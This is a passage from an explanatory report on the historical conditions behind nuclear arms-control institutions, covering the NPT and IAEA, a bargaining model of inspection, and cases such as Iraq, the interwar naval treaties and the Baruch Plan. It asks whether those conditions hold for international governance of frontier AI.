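# The historical conditions for arms-control institutions and whether they hold for AI

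## What arms-control institutions do and what is said to make them possible

An arms-control institution is a treaty or agency through which states limit weapons, or the technology behind them, and often check that others do the same. The usual definition of arms control comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who in 1961 described it as military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. Such cooperation is fairly uncommon. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes both the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany, and treaties that nearly every state joined by choice.

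### Rules and inspectors

The two institutions that come up most often in debates about AI are the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which do different jobs.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides its members into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others build them. All other members promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, meaning the IAEA's accounting, monitoring and inspection of civilian nuclear material. Every member keeps a right to peaceful nuclear technology and undertakes to negotiate toward disarmament. Any member may leave on three months'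 notice.

The IAEA was founded in 1957, eleven years before the NPT opened for signature, and concluded its first safeguards agreement in 1959, according to Suseanu's *The NPT and IAEA safeguards*. The IAEA explains that it is not a party to the NPT and has no power to ask states to join. A single article links it to the treaty. Under that article, each treaty member without nuclear weapons signs a separate agreement with the agency. Inspectors then carry out verification, checking that a party keeps its promises. In 2025 they made nearly 3,000 field visits to more than 1,400 sites, according to Sada Elbalad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* (2026).

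The treaty and the agency are legally separate, so a state can have one without the other. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the NPT but have agreements that place particular items under safeguards. Iran, by contrast, is still a member of the NPT, but inspectors have not entered the three nuclear sites that American and Israeli forces hit in June 2025. Tehran says inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens it, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* (2026). La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal from the treaty. The agency cannot force entry and can hold states only to conditions they have accepted, a point that Carl Robichaud treats as basic to the whole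 system in *Asterisk* (2023).

### Limits between rivals, and rules that keep others out

Arms control covers two kinds of bargain that people tend to confuse. In the first, rivals who both have a weapon agree to hold fewer of them, or none of a certain type. For example, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side gave up its missiles in return for the other doing the same, and if one cheated, the other could rearm.

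Nonproliferation is the other kind of arrangement, in which states that have the weapon and states that lack it agree that the second group will not acquire it. The exchange is unequal, so it needs more than reciprocity to sustain it, such as technical help, protection by an ally, or the threat of sanctions. The two kinds also have different records. Robichaud notes that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while at the end of the Cold War the two superpowers were still aiming some 57,000 of them at each other.

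The bargains affect one another. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) argues that superpower cooperation supported the global nonproliferation system, and that a three-way arms race among the United States, China and Russia would erode it. Still, an agreement between Washington and Beijing to restrain themselves requires different conditions from an agreement to restrain everyone else, so anyone who asks for "an NPT for AI" should say which bargain they mean.

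### Why the question comes up for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train them with very large amounts of compute, meaning specialized chips and the calculations done on them. The models are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reports a common definition under which they may have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. These features, together with the contest between the United States and China, make the Cold War a fairly obvious comparison. In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". That same year prominent researchers signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hatz found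 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Whether the IAEA is a good model is disputed, and the answer depends partly on why the nuclear institutions were created.

### Seven candidate conditions

Historians and political scientists have offered many explanations. Seven of them recur, and each is a claim that could turn out false.

1. *A danger shown in public.* Governments accept limits on themselves once officials and voters have seen what the weapon does.
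2. *Rivals who do not expect to win a race.* A state that thinks it will pull ahead loses by stopping.
3. *A shared interest of the leading states in keeping others out.* One leader cannot police newcomers if another leader arms them.
4. *An input that inspectors can count or see.* Nobody can check a promise about something invisible.
5. *Inspection that does not expose the inspected.* States refuse inspectors whose findings would help an enemy attack them.
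6. *A reward for those who give up the option.* Coercing every state costs too much, so most must comply willingly.
7. *A dominant state willing to pay and to bind itself.* Institutions need money and enforcement, and weaker states resent rules that the strongest escapes.

The case for the first condition starts with Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, observe that in late 1945 and 1946 people widely expected atomic bombs to destroy cities in any future major war. Plans that would normally have looked naive became official policy. Robichaud extends the argument to later shocks, noting that India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991 each led to tighter rules. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*,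 Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, calls the story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop proliferation "too simple". The dates support her view, since the IAEA was founded twelve years after Hiroshima and the NPT entered into force only in 1970. Zaidi and Dafoe also found that support for radical schemes could be fleeting. A visible disaster may better explain why governments make bold proposals than why they sign agreements.

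The key idea behind the second condition is mutual vulnerability, meaning that each rival can do the other unacceptable harm and neither can prevent it. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were mutually vulnerable. Gibbons and Herzog explain why in *Durable institution under fire?* (2021). Once both sides had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and hit back, and had begun to see their standoff as stable, neither could benefit any longer from the spread of weapons to third countries. Henry Kissinger had described invulnerable retaliatory forces as a precondition of arms control as early as about 1960, in a passage that Krepon quotes in *Defining Arms Control* (2009).

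Versailles is a difficult case for this view because the victors there had already won, so the condition applies at most to agreements that either side could have refused. Negotiating also doesn't prove that both sides have given up on winning. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer distinguishes three aims that states pursue in negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. He warns against reading talks as a sign of growing cooperation. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), Trachtenberg argues that meaningful agreements with China and Russia are impossible because they do not want the stability that the United States wants. That is too strong as a general rule, since bitter enemies have signed many agreements, but it is a fair warning against assuming that a rival has given up on winning.

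Coe and Vaynman (2015) give the main statement of the third condition in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. They argue that nonproliferation spreads widely only if the superpowers collude to coerce the holdouts. The superpowers were slow to collude. According to Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, each began sharing nuclear technology with its own allies in the 1950s, including France and China, and only then worked with the other to create the IAEA. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in a review summarized by Maddux (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, thinks the collusion account neglects the wider Cold War. In his view, parity and mutual vulnerability forced the two powers to accept the status quo in Europe, and cooperation against newcomers followed. If he is right, the third condition is partly a consequence of the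 second, and it would be a mistake to count them as separate evidence.

What inspectors can count depends on the technology. Rosenthal and Stern (2019), in the BlueDot Impact collection, point out that the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so controlling those materials reduces the risk of the weapon. Many proposals for AI treat chips as the equivalent material to control. Scharre (2018), in the same collection, notes that some successful bans have had no inspectors. States need transparency, which they can have without inspections when weapons are hard to hide, as missile-defense sites and warships are. Röhrlich adds that diplomats negotiated the line between peaceful and military nuclear work rather than deriving it from physics, and that most proliferation crises have been arguments about where it lies.

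The fifth condition is that monitoring reveals enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard this transparency–security trade-off as the main obstacle to arms control. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, give the example of inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons and also learn how to attack it. There is also a formal theory of this trade-off.

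Rewards matter mostly for nonproliferation. In Coe and Vaynman's account of superpower collusion, rewards are necessary because the superpowers can sustain punishment of a few states only if the rest comply under what Coe and Vaynman call a grand bargain. In Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, the superpowers likewise design a mix of "threats and bribes". The NPT's official reward is access to civilian nuclear technology. Robichaud thinks protection mattered too, because a state had to forgo the bomb to be protected by NATO or the Soviet Union. Access to civilian technology can also undermine nonproliferation, because the right to it may include enriching uranium, which can bring a law-abiding member very close to a weapon.

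The idea behind the seventh condition comes from the economist Charles Kindleberger, who argued that free trade needs a powerful state to support it. Gibbons and Herzog apply it to the NPT, where they judge that leadership from Washington and Moscow was pivotal. Robert Keohane and John Ikenberry doubt that regimes need a dominant power to survive, but Gibbons and Herzog reply that neither has examined nonproliferation in detail. Cass Sunstein (2007) attributes American leadership to self-interest. He argues that the United States backed the Montreal Protocol on ozone because the treaty would have benefited Americans even if no other country had complied, and opposed the Kyoto Protocol on climate because it calculated that the treaty would leave Americans worse off.

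A dominant state can, however, pay for an institution without being tightly bound by it. The NPT lets the five recognized nuclear powers keep their arsenals and commits them only to negotiate about disarmament, which other members have long called a double standard. The treaty has still lasted more than fifty years. Either the dominant state does not need to bind itself very tightly, or exempting it harms the institution only slowly.

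The list omits several commonly proposed conditions because historical evidence contradicts them. Egel and Vaynman show that states do not need good relations, trust, or a clean record of compliance to reach an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the INF Treaty amid deep tension, with a Soviet violation of an earlier treaty still unresolved. Vaynman explains the timing of agreements by political upheaval inside a rival, which makes the rival's intentions harder to read. A state that was sure the other side would cheat may then find a closely monitored deal worth the risk. This could explain when agreements happen among states that already meet the other conditions, so it competes with the list less than it might seem to.

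### What so few cases can show

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways. There are far fewer institutions with a standing inspectorate, and they are not independent cases, since the same superpowers and often the same inspectors appear in many of them. When most of the conditions were present together, as several scholars believe they were for the NPT, the historical record cannot show which of them made the institution possible.

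It is hard to tell how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved, because no one can observe what would have happened without it. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. The difference might be due to the treaty or to alliances, or the forecast might simply have been bad. Robichaud notes that forecasters of the time thought the barriers were technological when they were largely political. Scholars disagree about whether the treaty did much. Coe and Vaynman conclude that it substantially reduced proliferation, and they say that earlier studies found otherwise.

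The record is also skewed, because a catalog of signed agreements, such as Vaynman's, leaves out talks that collapsed and restraint that nobody wrote down. Even if every successful treaty had a powerful sponsor, that would show little unless we also knew how many sponsored attempts failed. The American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy failed even though it had a powerful sponsor and addressed a danger that everyone had just seen, so those two conditions together are not enough.

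Failures of that sort show that a condition is insufficient, not that it is necessary. A single institution that arose without a condition refutes the claim that it is necessary. Most of the seven conditions are probably just helpful, meaning that they make an institution more likely, and one counterexample does not refute that. Gibbons and Herzog compare designing a regime to baking bread: not every ingredient is essential, but most successful loaves share water, yeast, salt and flour.

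Sometimes the institution, or the work of negotiating it, produces the condition. This third possibility matters most for judging whether the time is right for AI arms control. Robichaud likens the early NPT to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier"; export controls, a larger inspectorate and a norm against acquiring the bomb came afterwards. Inspection has changed in the same way. Satellites gave the superpowers a way to check a rival without entering its territory, which diplomats call national technical means, and some agreements in the 1970s could rely on them instead of inspectors. Later, American and Soviet scientists ran joint experiments on measuring nuclear tests, and both governments revised their view of what their instruments could detect.

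## Why rivals rarely accept inspection

Satellites mattered so much to arms control because rivals have seldom let each other's inspectors in. Their reluctance seems odd given what arming costs. Governments spent roughly 2.2% of world output on their militaries in 2016, and two rivals who arm in step end up much poorer and no safer. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* argues that the usual explanation, fear that the other side will cheat in secret, can't fully explain this. A state can always prove its compliance by giving the other side enough access to its territory, and inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. The paper proposes that the access itself is dangerous, which creates a transparency–security trade-off, and it uses a model to work out when that trade-off rules out an agreement.

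### The model

Coe and Vaynman model two states, A and B, where B might build a new weapon and A wants to prevent it. In each period they divide a set of disputed issues worth 1 in total. A either proposes a division or takes some costly action, such as an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The model treats any of these actions as a conflict that ends the bargaining. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it then decides, out of A's sight, whether to invest in arms. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns of it at once, because B wants the leverage that the weapon brings. If it fails, A may or may not notice the attempt.

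Without a deal, B arms and stays closed, and A either tolerates this or responds with force or arms of its own. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that B stays closed to keep A from learning anything useful for a fight, not to hide the arming, which A already expects. A state that turns inspectors away may therefore have no weapons program to hide.

In a deal, A gives B a better share in each period and B refrains from arming. If A catches B cheating, the better share ends. When B stays closed and A relies on its own intelligence, a deal is possible only if

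δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W−V]

The symbols mean the following.

- δ, a number below 1, is how much a payoff in the next period is worth today.
- λ is the chance that one period's investment gives B the weapon.
- τ is the chance that A detects an investment B has made in that period.
- S is the surplus from having a deal: the value of all present and future periods, 1/(1−δ), minus what the two states would get without one.
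- k is what one period's investment costs B.
- W is B's payoff from conflict once it has the weapon.
- V is B's payoff if the deal collapses before it has the weapon.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left-hand side is what B stands to lose by cheating. S is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, and B forfeits it if the weapon appears or A detects a failed attempt.

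Suppose δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, W−V = 2 and S = 0.5. The right-hand side is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 2, or 0.26. The left-hand side is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 0.5, or 0.09 + 0.36τ. The deal holds only if τ is at least 0.17/0.36, so A needs at least about a 47% chance of detecting cheating in each period. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

The requirement is very sensitive to speed. If λ rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and nothing else changes, A needs to detect about 97% of cheating. The requirement also depends on how much a violation matters. A limit of one hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance less.

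### How inspection can defeat itself

If B opens up to inspection, τ rises. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned nothing of military use, some imperfect level of inspection would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. The proof assumes that periods are short, so B can't get far before A reacts. The result is therefore less reassuring for a weapon that might arrive in one jump. In the example above, even certain detection fails to support a deal once λ passes roughly 0.31.

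Real inspectors do learn things of military use, and this changes the sums in two ways. A would do better in a conflict and B worse, so S and V in the first inequality have to reflect a conflict fought with that knowledge. There is also a second condition. Writing X for A's payoff from conflict while B is open, and V₀ for B's payoff without a deal once it has closed again, it is

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V₀] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

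An inspection deal must give the inspecting state at least as much as it could get by exploiting what the inspectors have learned. It must also give the inspected state at least as much as it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. The deal may not produce enough value to satisfy both.

To continue the example, let the total value be 10 and W be 3, and suppose that without a deal conflict follows, worth 8.5 to A and 1 to B. That leaves the surplus of 0.5. Now suppose that what inspectors learn would shift 0.2 of the value of a conflict from B to A. A's stronger position would leave less to reward B with, and the share of cheating A needs to detect would rise from 47% to 57%. If A's own intelligence catches 40% of cheating and inspectors raise that to 55%, the deal still fails, though 55% would have been enough if the inspectors had learned nothing else.

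| Value that shifts from B to A | Detection that A needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 57% |
| 0.25 | No level is enough |

In the last row, A could get 8.75 by attacking, so the deal can offer B at most 1.25. B could get about 1.29 by throwing the inspectors out and arming, so B would do better by breaking the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this upper limit on openness the security requirement. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real pair of states, so the model can be used to understand what makes a deal harder, but not to forecast any particular deal.

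How much a state risks by admitting inspectors depends on the activity they are checking and on what else is nearby. Factories that produce uranium or plutonium for bombs are large and few, and they work slowly. Turning the material into a weapon is a smaller job. A state could do it at many military bases and claim to be testing ordinary explosives, so a ban on that step alone would require inspectors in far more sensitive places. A country with a free press and privately owned plants has less to lose from inspection than one where the army runs the plants and the government conceals the state of the economy.

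### Iraq after 1991

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003 largely to end programs that were no longer running. Both governments would have done better with a deal in which Iraq disarmed and proved it, and the United States left it alone.

American intelligence could not have policed such a deal on its own. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War, and the failure to detect it led to reform of the IAEA's safeguards. Iraq then went on hiding most of its biological program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Inspectors therefore needed to go almost everywhere, including Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programs.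 But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also handled his personal security.

The United States was meanwhile helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. On captured tapes, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior US officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Koblentz found no evidence for the popular alternative explanation that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran, and a good deal against it.

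Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's strongest case, because the records show what its leaders feared. They also conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. That seems less certain, because Washington was trying to remove Saddam throughout and might not have settled for disarming him.

In principle, an international inspectorate avoids the problem by reporting only whether a state complies. The inspectors in Iraq worked for such a body, the United Nations Special Commission, but that didn't help once the CIA had infiltrated the commission. Of the seven conditions, Iraq most clearly lacked the fifth, inspection that does not expose the inspected state. This was partly because the seventh was also missing, since the dominant state demanded inspections without binding itself to use them only for disarmament.

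### Ships, aircraft and armies between the wars

Between the two world wars the great powers discussed limits on ships, aircraft and armies, but agreed only on ships. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. Neither treaty provided for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about one in good time. Spies would miss small excesses in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought these hardly mattered.

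Aircraft and armies were harder to limit because a factory that made commercial planes could switch quickly to military ones, and conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men. Inspectors could have coped with these problems, as Allied inspectors had in defeated Germany. Even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that supervision there had worked.

Britain would not accept the same inspections at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty considered this tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. British ministers worried most about France finding out, even though it was a friendly country. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty to defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how little that promise was worth. The Americans did not want Japan to find out too much about their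 defenses in the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records for some scholars' suggestion that states in this period tried to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Delegations argued about which weapons were offensive, but each tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive.

The naval treaties fit the seven conditions unevenly. They plainly met the fourth, something outsiders can count, and avoided the fifth by having no inspectors. The third and sixth, keeping newcomers out and rewarding those who abstain, hardly applied to rivals who already had fleets. The United States hosted the first conference and limited its own navy, which fits the seventh. The first fits only loosely, because the public had just lived through a world war but battleships had done little of the killing. The second is doubtful, because the United States could probably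 have outbuilt everyone else. The treaties did not survive political change in Japan and Germany.

### The Cold War, and the 40% figure

American and Soviet officials recognized the trade-off early. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA noted that freer inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but put more American secrets at risk, and tried to work out which side would learn more. Coe and Vaynman compare negotiations that failed with similar ones that succeeded. A proposed freeze on missiles and bombers failed in 1964, when the United States thought it needed inspectors in Soviet factories but privately did not want Soviet inspectors in its own. The SALT I talks succeeded in 1972, once satellites could count missile launchers. The INF Treaty needed inspectors because it covered mobile missiles that satellites could miss. Both sides accepted them in 1987, after American engineers had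 devised a factory-gate sensor that could recognize a banned missile and reveal little else.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure measures the size of the cases, not how much of the spending was due to the trade-off. Estimating that would require knowing what the rivals would have agreed to if inspection had been harmless.

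### Domestic politics and the hope of winning

Many scholars instead blame domestic politics, particularly hawks who block treaties. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how much monitoring it takes to deter cheating. If inspection revealed nothing useful to a rival, a government could adopt whatever level of monitoring its most suspicious faction wanted. This is a good reply where hawks sincerely want verification, but some demands for inspection are insincere. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad.

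Politics also affects how severe the trade-off looks. In August 1986 the head of the Soviet General Staff warned the Politburo that foreign inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were. The political members outvoted him. Soviet leaders had come to think that secrecy protected the army's reputation more than it protected the country. The divisions were no stronger than before, but inspection became acceptable because political leaders, rather than the General Staff, were judging the risk.

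Another explanation is that states avoid limits because they hope to win. Maurer emphasizes that Washington favored limits on the weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state bent on superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost, and a deal would be cheaper than a race. Their argument requires both sides to expect the same outcome from the race, which they do in the model because each state knows all the payoffs. If both states instead expect to come out ahead, their expectations add up to more than there is to divide, and neither sees a surplus to share. The model therefore assumes something close to the second condition, that rivals do not expect to win, and can't be used as evidence against that condition.

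A more basic objection is that inspection matters only once both sides want a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that today's great powers do. Their leaders see little harm in going without one. Their predecessors became alarmed only after the Cuban missile crisis, and each further year without nuclear use makes that alarm harder to revive. Leaders also try to get something in return for agreeing. If the United States looks eager for limits, Russia may ask for concessions over Ukraine, and the more Americans stress the value of a crisis hotline, the more China can signal resolve by not answering it. In the model's terms, Weisiger describes leaders who believe the surplus is small. A smaller surplus raises the level of detection that a deal needs, so the political and technical obstacles make each other worse.

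### Which technologies are hardest to limit

The trade-off is much worse for some weapons than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute this to two properties of dual-use technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions follow the same path of development, how states deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, a state needs more monitoring of its rival.

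Integration is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its price. When integration is high, inspectors learn more by accident. An inspector in a drone factory may learn the weaknesses of many other drones and see commercial designs worth stealing, while an inspector in a uranium plant learns little about the army.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 episodes.

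| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles (2 episodes): long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements with no inspectors or restricted ones (16): warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Intrusive inspection, but tolerable (6): nuclear materials, chemical weapons | "Dead zone" (5): cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

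They found only one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, and they consider it flawed because of its verification problems. The nuclear case shows why the second property matters. Civilian and military nuclear plants can look identical, yet states accepted inspectors. In 1967, West German officials objected that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not mention any wider military risk.

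Space technology is probably the best test, because it moved from one category to another. Early satellites did a few specialized jobs, and American officials were confident that they could spot a nuclear weapon in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to dock with satellites, which is useful for both repair and sabotage, and armies and companies came to depend on satellites for many more purposes. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons then failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that the disclosures involved in inspection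 could be an unacceptable risk. The two governments signed the SALT II agreement on missiles in June 1979, during the first round of these talks, so poor relations can't fully explain the failures.

One reason for caution is that Vaynman and Volpe coded the cases themselves and count several, including hypersonic vehicles and airships, as neither supporting nor contradicting the theory. Another is that they explain the success of SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman, although Vaynman is an author of both papers. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the move of Soviet missiles into silos, which made the missiles look different from space-launch rockets. Both changes happened between the failed freeze and SALT I, so comparing those two cases alone cannot show how much each change contributed.

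They left out enabling technologies, such as electricity and microprocessors, because they thought states gain little from limiting them. Including them would have made arms-control agreements in the dead zone look even rarer. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and suggest that states limit what they do with AI rather than what they possess, even though states could then respond to violations only after the damage was done.

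### When adversaries take the risk

The properties of a weapon usually change slowly, so they don't explain why rivals accept inspectors in a particular year after refusing them for decades. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* points to political upheaval, which makes a suspicious state willing to risk a closely monitored deal. Upheaval also affects states that trust each other. A state that is 90% sure its rival will behave doesn't need a treaty and can save the cost of monitoring. If the rival then gets a new leader, reshuffles its cabinet or faces a wave of riots, the state becomes less sure, and it may hedge by putting an informal understanding into writing with some light reporting. Neither the suspicious state nor the trusting one needs evidence that the rival's new leadership is better than the old.

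Vaynman's main example of taking a risk is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers met with him and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Months earlier, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal. Vaynman also examines the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which followed food riots in Egypt and a change of leadership in Israel. Her example of hedging is the 1999 Lahore Declaration, which India and Pakistan reached after relations had improved modestly and both countries had changed governments.

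Statistical evidence also supports this. Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, on which the book is based, used data on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences. Still, upheaval is far more common than arms control. The Soviet Union changed leaders in 1982 and 1984, and neither change produced a missile treaty.

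Upheaval may also help little unless someone has already devised a form of inspection that both sides can tolerate. In late 1983, just after the first round of INF talks collapsed, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor the gates of missile factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the laboratory was working on specific designs by 1986 and built a full-scale demonstration site, so the method was available when Gorbachev's government became willing to consider it.

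## The Baruch Plan of 1946

To make inspection tolerable, a group of American experts proposed in 1946 that an international body should own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, so that there would be much less to inspect. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe such schemes as far more radical than anything governments seriously discussed for other weapons in the 1940s. One of them nonetheless became official American policy, in altered form, as the Baruch Plan, which had failed by the end of that year.

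In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada committed themselves to international control of atomic energy, on the grounds that the bomb was more destructive than any earlier weapon, that there was no adequate defense against it, and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Secretary of State James Byrnes then asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for the talks, and the committee handed most of the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group. Three others were business executives, and the fifth was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer taught the rest the physics and wrote much of their report.

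### Why the consultants preferred ownership

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system but gave up. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, explains why. Peaceful and military nuclear work share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with a lawful plant. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the operators, because they could not look for a factory if they had never heard of the principle it worked on. Few able scientists would want to make a career of such policing. Above all, countries with rival nuclear industries would suspect each other of cheating, and that suspicion would give them a reason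 to cheat.

The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority instead. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate all plants that made material suitable for bombs. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. It would license governments and companies to do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive tracers.

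Ownership by the Authority would make cheating easier to recognize. Any uranium mine run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, whereas a mine would not be evidence of cheating if countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes. This was practical because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits form only in unusual geological conditions. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the Authority would detect more cheating for a given amount of access.

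The authority would still need extensive access to member countries. Its geologists would have the right to survey any region, and to return when new knowledge made that worthwhile. Its engineers would work permanently inside member countries. Barnard and colleagues noted with approval that these engineers would learn about national activities and trends, but a secretive government would see that as a drawback.

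The Authority could not defend its plants against their host governments, so it would spread them among countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants within reach. The aim was to give enough warning of an atomic war to rule out a surprise attack.

One technical safeguard, "denatured" fuel, was weak from the start. Countries could run their own power reactors because the Authority would supply fuel mixed with another isotope that made it unsuitable for bombs. According to the report itself, a capable state could undo this with considerable effort. The State Department press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), issued twelve days after the report was published, announced that General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, had already convened scientists to discuss how much safety denaturing offered. Zaidi and Dafoe consider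 the report's reliance on denaturing misguided.

### What Baruch and Gromyko proposed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of the plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, kept the Authority but called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Under his plan, none of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto that punishment. Baruch also wanted to leave more of the industry in private hands.

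Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal that began with disarmament.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main international task** | Own the mines and dangerous plants | Own or manage dangerous plants; license and inspect the rest | Share information and oversee a ban |
| **When the United States gives up its bombs** | At a stage left to negotiation | Once controls and penalties are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
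| **Response to violations** | Other states act, alone or together | International punishment, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own laws; the veto stays |

### The sequencing problem

The two governments disagreed most fundamentally about whether controls should come before or after the United States gave up its lead. With good reason, a state that is ahead, as the United States was then in nuclear weapons and is now in AI, won't give up its lead before controls work, and a state that is behind won't accept controls that freeze that lead.

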